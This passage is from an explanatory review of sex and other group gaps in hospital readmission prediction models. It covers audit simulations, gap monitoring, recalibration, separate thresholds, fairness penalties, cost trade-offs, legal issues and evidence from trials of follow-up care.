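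The size of a gap was a poor guide to the evidence for it. The gap by race was 27 points and was significant in 11 of the 16 tasks, but the smallest group had only nine patients with the outcome. The gap by access to food was 18.5 points and was significant in all 16 tasks, and the smallest group had 123 patients with the outcome. The largest gap was 70 points, between combinations of race and insurance. Roy and colleagues did not test it, and the smallest group had an average of three patients with the outcome.

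The reported minimum detectable gaps seem too high, because nine comparisons were significant in every task with gaps below, at or only slightly above those minimums. The minimums appear to be based on the number of patients in one simulated cohort, whereas the tests pooled three. With pooled data, the minimum for sex would be nearer 9 points.

Another of their tables contains the mistake the method should prevent. With 8,000 patients per group, it gives a 73% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, but also a smallest detectable gap of 1.6 points. The first figure fits a calculation that counts only the patients with the outcome, and the second fits one that counts all 8,000.

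### A diagnostic that failed without warning

KAISEN also tests for the cause of a gap. It replaces the values in suspected proxy columns with those of a reference group, and a large change in predictions suggests that the model is the cause. It also compares predictions with recorded outcomes in the affected group, where a large mismatch suggests errors in the records.

When there was only one cause and the diagnostic had the right columns, it was correct in all 144 cases. Roy and colleagues then gave it unrelated columns in 48 cases where the model was at fault. It got all 48 wrong without giving any warning, reporting no material disparity in 36 and attributing the disparity to the records in 12. When both causes were present, it identified only the model in 21 of 48 cases and only the records in the other 27.

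A hospital could easily make the first mistake. If its model underestimates women's risk of readmission because of how it uses earlier admissions, an audit that tests only blood results could miss the problem. Roy and colleagues recommend choosing which columns to test before the audit and publishing the list with the result.

### Alarms for a growing gap

The last part of KAISEN monitors a gap over time. In this test, the gap was between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance. For each window of 1,200 patients, it subtracts the baseline average and an allowance of 0.5 points from the gap, then adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. With a baseline of 20 points, gaps of 28, 31 and 30 would bring the total from zero to 27.5. At the middle setting, the total averaged 31 when the alarm went off.

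| Alarm setting | Changes detected, of 48 | False alarms | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 41 | 59 | 1,800 patients |
| Middle | 40 | 27 | 3,000 patients |
| Strict | 38 | 11 | 3,400 patients |

At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three random seeds, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The 48 runs therefore behave more like three independent tests than 48. A hospital that tunes the alarm on one group of patients can't assume it will work on another group.

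Monitoring the gap between women and men in the share of readmissions missed would be harder still. At a readmission rate of 11%, a window of 1,200 patients includes about 66 readmissions for each sex, and the gap has a standard error of 8.5 percentage points.

### What synthetic data cannot show

Simulations let researchers check an audit against a known answer, but they can't show how large gaps are in real hospitals. Sex had the smallest gap in 15 of KAISEN's 16 tasks because of how Roy and colleagues generated the patients. Alu and colleagues chose the effect of sex themselves. They also generated readmissions with the same kind of equation that their regression uses, which favoured the regression over the forest.

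Success in a simulation may also depend on information that no hospital has. KAISEN's diagnostic, for example, compares each case with a matched copy of the data in which the disparity is absent. Errors in real records can also be hard to separate from ordinary differences in how staff document care. Roy and colleagues recommend testing next on readmissions in MIMIC-IV and reporting the number of readmitted patients in the smallest group beside each gap. They propose comparing patients by race and insurance, not by sex.

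## What can be done about a gap, and what does it cost?

A hospital can usually close a gap in missed readmissions by flagging women at a lower predicted risk than men. If it has a fixed number of follow-up places, some men will lose theirs to women at lower risk, and how much this matters depends on the difference in risk. Training a model with a penalty for unfairness has mostly made predictions worse. Trials also raise doubts about whether follow-up helps flagged patients at all, and there seems to be no good evidence on whether any benefit differs by sex.

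### Recalibrating by sex

To recalibrate by sex, a hospital fits separate curves relating scores to outcomes for women and men, then replaces each patient's score with the readmission rate on the curve for their sex. If 14 of every 100 women with a score of 20% are readmitted, a woman's score of 20% becomes 14%.

Recalibration corrects wrong scores, but it doesn't necessarily narrow a gap in missed cases. In the hypothetical hospital where every patient has a known risk of 5% or 25%, the scores are already right, so recalibration would leave the false negative rate at 44% for women and 23% for men.

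Recalibrating by sex can even create a gap in missed readmissions. Suppose a model has the Dutch AUC of 0.63, its inputs carry no information about patients' sex, and it misses 41% of readmissions in both sexes at a threshold of 11%. Its scores are too high for women and too low for men. After recalibration, it would miss 52% of readmissions among women and 31% among men, according to the bell-curve formula.

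Recalibration also cannot separate patients who have different risks but the same score. In the earlier example of a faulty model, 200 women with a 25% risk and 600 women with a 5% risk all had a score of 5%. Recalibration would raise all 800 scores to 10%, which is still below the 20% threshold, so the hospital would miss the same 80 readmissions.

Roy and colleagues found no reliable benefit from recalibrating by group in their simulated patients. The equalized-odds gap changed by an average of +0.9 percentage points (interval −0.7 to +2.4), whereas separate thresholds narrowed it in all 48 runs. They warn that an audit reporting only calibration would have counted the recalibration as a success.

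### A lower threshold for women

Separate thresholds work on any model that produces a score, including one that a hospital buys and can't retrain. *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net* (Mackin, Major and colleagues, 2025) describes their use at NYC Health + Hospitals, a public hospital system. The team compared a readmission model's false negative rates by sex, race, language and insurance, then adjusted the thresholds by insurance, not sex.

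Evidence on using separate thresholds for women and men comes from other conditions. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports that a model with a single threshold detected 75.4% of women's past heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. Separate thresholds closed the gap. Removing sex from the model left a gap of about 4 percentage points and reduced specificity more than any other correction.

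In *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury*, Hwang, Son and colleagues (2026) cut an equalized-odds gap from 38 points to 16 by using separate thresholds for women and men. But only 13 women in the study were reinjured, so changing the prediction for one of them would move women's false negative rate by nearly 8 points. A hospital that sets a threshold using so few cases may be correcting a gap that arose by chance.

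The two-band hospital shows the drawbacks that equalizing FNRs can have. It starts with 600 places, enough for the 400 men and 200 women at 25% risk. Lowering women's FNR to the men's 23% means flagging about 385 more women, all at 5% risk, to reach 19 more readmissions. The 600 men at 5% risk still get no places, although 30 of them will be readmitted.

The table assumes, as before, that follow-up costs $300 and prevents one in ten of the readmissions it reaches, each costing $15,000.

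| | One threshold, 600 places | Equal FNR, 985 places | Equal FNR, 600 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 200 | 585 | 286 |
| Men flagged | 400 | 400 | 314 |
| Women's readmissions reached | 50 | 69 | 54 |
| Men's readmissions reached | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| FNR: women, men | 44%, 23% | 23%, 23% | 40%, 40% |
| FPR: women, men | 16%, 34% | 57%, 34% | 25%, 27% |
| Net saving | $45,000 | −$42,000 | $19,000 |

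The extra 385 places cost about $115,000 and prevent about two readmissions, or $60,000 for each one prevented. They also reverse the gap in false alarms, so women now have them more often than men.

If the hospital can support only 600 patients, closing the gap means moving follow-up from 86 men at 25% risk to 86 women at 5% risk. The hospital then reaches about 4 more of the women who would be readmitted and about 22 fewer of the men. The gap closes mostly because the hospital misses more men. Requiring an FNR of 23% for women would leave 15 places for men, and the hospital would miss 97% of men's readmissions.

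*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes judging a model by the benefit to each group after subtracting the cost of false alarms, with special attention to the group that gains least. In the two-band hospital, that group is women, whose follow-up saves a net $15,000, compared with $30,000 for men. Equalizing FNRs within 600 places turns the women's net saving into a loss of about $4,000. These figures count only the hospital's money, and a woman who avoids a readmission because of the change is still better off.

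### When closing the gap is cheap

The two-band example makes the trade-off for equality look worse than it often is, because it has no patients with a risk between 5% and 25%. In a real hospital, many patients are just above or just below the threshold.

In the earlier Dutch example with room for one patient in five, a single threshold of 14.6% gave FNRs of 77% for women and 58% for men. Thresholds of 12.9% for women and 16.0% for men would make both FNRs 67%. With 1,000 patients of each sex, about 70 men with an average risk of 15% would lose their places to 70 women with an average risk of 14%. The hospital would reach 73 readmissions instead of 74.

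Closing the 19-point gap would therefore mean reaching one fewer readmission. The loss is small because the model is weak and gives most patients similar scores, so swapping some of them makes little difference. This result assumes that the predicted risks are accurate and that the scores follow bell curves, but a hospital can check it directly by listing the patients who would swap places and comparing their predicted risks.

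When places are very scarce, a hospital can equalize FNRs without reaching fewer readmissions. If the two-band hospital had 300 places for its 600 patients at 25% risk, it would reach 75 readmissions however it divided them. Giving 123 places to women and 177 to men would make both FNRs 66%. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* suggests plotting the possible thresholds under a capacity limit to show how much total benefit a hospital gives up for each gain to the worst-off group.

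### Are different thresholds fair, and are they legal?

The main argument against separate thresholds for women and men is that a woman and a man with the same risk get different treatment. *Designing equitable algorithms* treats calibration as a principle of fairness because calibrated scores allow people at similar risk to be treated alike. In its diabetes screening example, leaving race and ethnicity out of the model would deny screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, and screen about 9% of white patients who could expect a net cost. This supports using group membership to make risk estimates accurate, but not to change the threshold afterwards.

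Unlike a troponin level, an accurate predicted readmission risk of 15% means the same thing in women and men. Doctors' separate troponin limits for the two sexes are therefore not a precedent for separate risk thresholds.

The argument for a lower threshold for women is strongest when the scores are inaccurate. If hospital records miss more of women's returns, a woman scored at 13% may really have the same risk as a man scored at 15%. A lower threshold would also be right if follow-up helped women more. For example, if it prevented one in eight of women's readmissions and one in ten of men's, it would pay for itself at a risk of 16% for women and 20% for men. A hospital needs evidence beyond a gap in FNRs to support either claim.

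Some people will still want thresholds that give returning women the same chance of help as returning men, even when the scores are accurate and the benefits are equal. That seems reasonable in the Dutch example, where so little is lost, but it is hard to defend to the men at 25% risk in the two-band hospital. The hospital would also need a rule for patients whose recorded sex is "unknown".

US law doesn't clearly settle whether a hospital may set different thresholds for women and men. The ban on sex discrimination in Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act doesn't mention thresholds. Congress has rejected the same practice elsewhere: the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans different cutoff scores by sex on employment tests, but that ban doesn't cover patients. Public hospitals must also follow the Constitution. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), the Supreme Court required an "exceedingly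 persuasive justification" for government rules that treat women and men differently.

Using sex as an input may be easier to defend than setting different thresholds for women and men. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court accepted that COMPAS, a criminal risk assessment tool, used sex because it made the predictions more accurate. No court seems to have ruled on readmission thresholds that differ by sex. A hospital would probably find them easier to defend if it could show that the difference reflects medical need and not only a wish for equal error rates.

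### Training with a fairness penalty

A model normally learns by minimising its prediction error. A fairness penalty adds a second term:

prediction error + λ × difference between the groups' scores

A larger λ brings the groups' scores closer together but lowers the model's accuracy. The penalty can compare women with men among all patients (demographic parity), among only those who return (equal opportunity), or separately among those who return and those who don't (equalized odds).

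In their 2020 study, Pfohl and colleagues tested six such penalties on neural networks. They used records from Stanford, insurance claims for 8.1 million patients, and intensive-care records from Boston, and covered 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient grouping. Thirty-day readmission was an outcome in the first two databases. In the claims data, 7.7% of women and 9.4% of men were readmitted.

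Penalties for equalized odds and equal opportunity nearly always reduced accuracy for every group, with larger reductions as λ increased, and generally worsened calibration. Penalties for demographic parity had more varied effects, and sometimes changed performance very little. In one case the AUC for Black patients at Stanford rose from 0.66 to 0.69, but the test set included so few of their readmissions that the increase could easily be due to chance.

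The penalties usually reduced the difference they targeted, but readmission at Stanford was an exception when women and men were compared. With the largest equal-opportunity penalty, the difference between the scores of women and men who were readmitted rose from 0.0056 to 0.0069. Each figure is the sum of the women's and men's distances from the scores of all readmitted patients. On this scale, 0.01 is one percentage point of risk, so the difference was small even before the penalty.

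Pfohl and colleagues don't explain the failure. One possible reason is that each training step used 512 patients, about 26 of whom were readmitted. If the penalty was calculated at each step, it compared roughly 13 women with 13 men, so it would have been very noisy.

In the claims data, making women's and men's readmission scores more alike overall conflicted with making them alike among patients who were readmitted. A developer who chose the wrong penalty could therefore widen the gap.

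These were early results, and Pfohl and colleagues acknowledged that setting a firm limit on the difference might reduce accuracy less than a penalty would. They then studied predictions of ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with several penalties and with methods that concentrate on the group with the worst predictions. Fairness training typically gave no group more net benefit than ordinary training followed by a sensible choice of threshold.

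That result confirms the earlier warning, but it holds only when outcomes are recorded equally well for every group and the hospital can choose its threshold without a limit on places. Readmission models often don't meet these conditions. Fairness methods could therefore still help in a hospital with too few nurses or incomplete records, but the 2022 study makes ordinary training the better starting point.

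### Mitigation studies on readmission data

Reweighting changes how much each patient counts during training. In the two-band hospital, 90 women and 130 men return. If sex and readmission were unrelated, 110 of each would return, so each returning woman counts as 110/90, or 1.22 patients, and each returning man as 0.85. Similar weights apply to patients who don't return. A model that uses sex would then no longer be calibrated, because it would score the high-risk women at 29% and the high-risk men at 22%, although all of them have a 25% risk. With a threshold of 20%, the hospital would still flag the same patients, so the gap wouldn't change.

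In *A Machine Learning Model for Predicting, Diagnosing, and Mitigating Health Disparities*, Raza used this method on the public diabetes file. The ratio of favourable predictions for disadvantaged and advantaged groups rose from 0.750 to 1.012, and balanced accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.2%. The paper reports a single ratio covering groups defined by sex, race and age, and gives no separate results for women and men.

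The reported accuracy is also implausible. Under the bell-curve assumption, a balanced accuracy of 84% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92, while sounder work on this file reaches 0.63 to 0.68. For one competing method, the ratio is 0.132 in the table but above 1.25 in the text, which would reverse the direction of the bias.

*Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An, 2026), a more careful study of the same file, found mixed effects from weighting patients by race and adding information about missing data. The largest difference between racial groups in the share flagged fell from 21 to 12 percentage points. But sensitivity became less equal, as the ratio of the lowest group's sensitivity to the highest group's fell from 44% to 29%, with wide intervals around both figures. The AUC fell slightly, from 0.648 to 0.640.

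The Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.231 to 0.213, but predicting the average risk for everyone would score 0.099. Both models were trained with extra weight on readmitted patients, which probably raised their Brier scores. On synthetic Medicare claims, the difference in flag rates grew from 69 to 73 percentage points. The only result the paper reports for women and men is that their AUCs were similar.

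Shih and colleagues report results by sex but didn't try to correct the differences. Their models used nearly two million New York hospital stays, and the AUC was 0.71 for women and 0.67 for men. Women had 15% lower odds of readmission. They don't mention excluding childbirth stays, and including them could produce both differences. They conclude that researchers need to remove biases from the data, but it would be worth first repeating the comparison without obstetric patients.

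Adisa made no correction either. Only Pfohl and colleagues tested a correction aimed at sex, and they measured differences in scores, not missed cases at a hospital's threshold. So none of these studies shows how much a correction would reduce the share of women's readmissions that a model misses.

The best method also depends on what a hospital can change. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of opioid treatment, recommends reweighting as a simple first step for organisations that can retrain their models, fairness constraints for those with more technical staff, and separate thresholds when the model can't be changed. This is sound practical advice, but the easiest method to apply may not suit a particular gap.

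### Better outcome data

If the recorded outcome is wrong for one group, correcting it addresses the cause of the gap. Developers did this for the US model that used healthcare spending as a stand-in for medical need, changing it to predict future illness instead. According to *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*, a scoping review, the change greatly increased the share of Black patients who could receive extra help.

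For readmissions, a hospital could add returns to other hospitals, observation stays and deaths to its outcome data. This could narrow the gap a lot if the records miss more women than men. In the earlier example, where one in ten women who needed to return stayed at home, complete outcomes would lower women's FNR from 46% to the men's 36% without separate thresholds. But the hospital would have to contact patients after discharge to find those women. If women do return less often, better records would leave the gap in place.

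### Do flagged patients benefit?

A patient the model misses loses something only if follow-up care works. *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk* (Donzé, John and colleagues, 2023) tested this in 1,386 patients at four Swiss hospitals, all with a high score on a simplified version of HOSPITAL. Half received usual care. For the other half, nurses checked medicines, spent 15 minutes teaching patients about their illnesses, planned a visit to their own doctor, and phoned them around days 3 and 14.

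Within 30 days, 21.0% of patients with extra support had an unplanned readmission or died, compared with 19.3% of those without it, a difference of 1.7 percentage points (interval −2.5 to +5.9). Poor delivery probably doesn't explain the lack of a clear benefit, since 98% of the supported patients had their medicines checked. More of the supported patients died (4.6% against 2.6%), but this was one of many secondary results and could be due to chance.

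The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit. Preventing one in ten readmissions would lower the readmission rate by 1.8 percentage points, and the trial's interval for readmission alone runs from a drop of 2.9 points to a rise of 5.4. The assumption behind the cost calculations above is therefore possible but unproven.

A trial in Singapore, *Transitional care for the highest risk patients*, enrolled 840 patients with a LACE score of at least 10 and two or more unscheduled readmissions in the previous 90 days. A team monitored half of them after discharge and saw them early in a clinic. Readmissions did not fall significantly in this group, although its patients were more satisfied with their care.

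*Transitional care interventions reduce unplanned hospital readmissions in high-risk older adults* describes a trial with a better result. The trial selected people aged 65 or over by individual risk factors, such as living alone or a history of depression, instead of a score. It excluded nursing-home residents, wheelchair users and people with cognitive problems to focus on patients who could still respond well to early help. This suggests that the patients most likely to return may not be the ones who benefit most. The Swiss results are consistent with this, since the intervention seemed to increase readmissions or deaths among nursing-home residents. But the trials tested different kinds of care, so patient selection may not explain the difference in results.

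Observational evidence is more favourable. *Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net Through AI and Automation* (2025) reports that a health system met its readmission targets and improved equity after introducing AI and automated tools. The study compared periods between 2015 and 2023, so other changes, including the pandemic, could have contributed.

Donzé and colleagues planned to compare effects by illness, living situation, insurance and risk score, but not by sex, although 49% of the patients were women. A comparison by sex would have been imprecise anyway, because the interval around the difference between the effects in women and men would have extended about 8 points either way.

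The Swiss and Singapore trials also included only high-risk patients, so they can't show whether follow-up helps the low-risk women whom a hospital would add to equalize FNRs. If it doesn't help them, equalizing the rates won't reduce readmissions among women.

### Changing the intervention instead of the model

A hospital could offer cheaper support to everyone below the threshold. In the two-band example, a $30 phone call to each of the 1,400 patients at 5% risk would cost $42,000 and cover the remaining 70 readmissions, 40 among women and 30 among men. The calls would pay for themselves if they prevented more than one in 25 of those readmissions. Adding 385 full places to equalize FNRs would cost almost three times as much and cover only 19 of them.

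One in 25 may still be too optimistic, because two calls and a lot of other support had no clear effect in Switzerland. A hospital could test this by randomly choosing which low-risk patients to phone and comparing readmissions among women and men. The results would also give it the evidence to decide whether women and men should have different thresholds.
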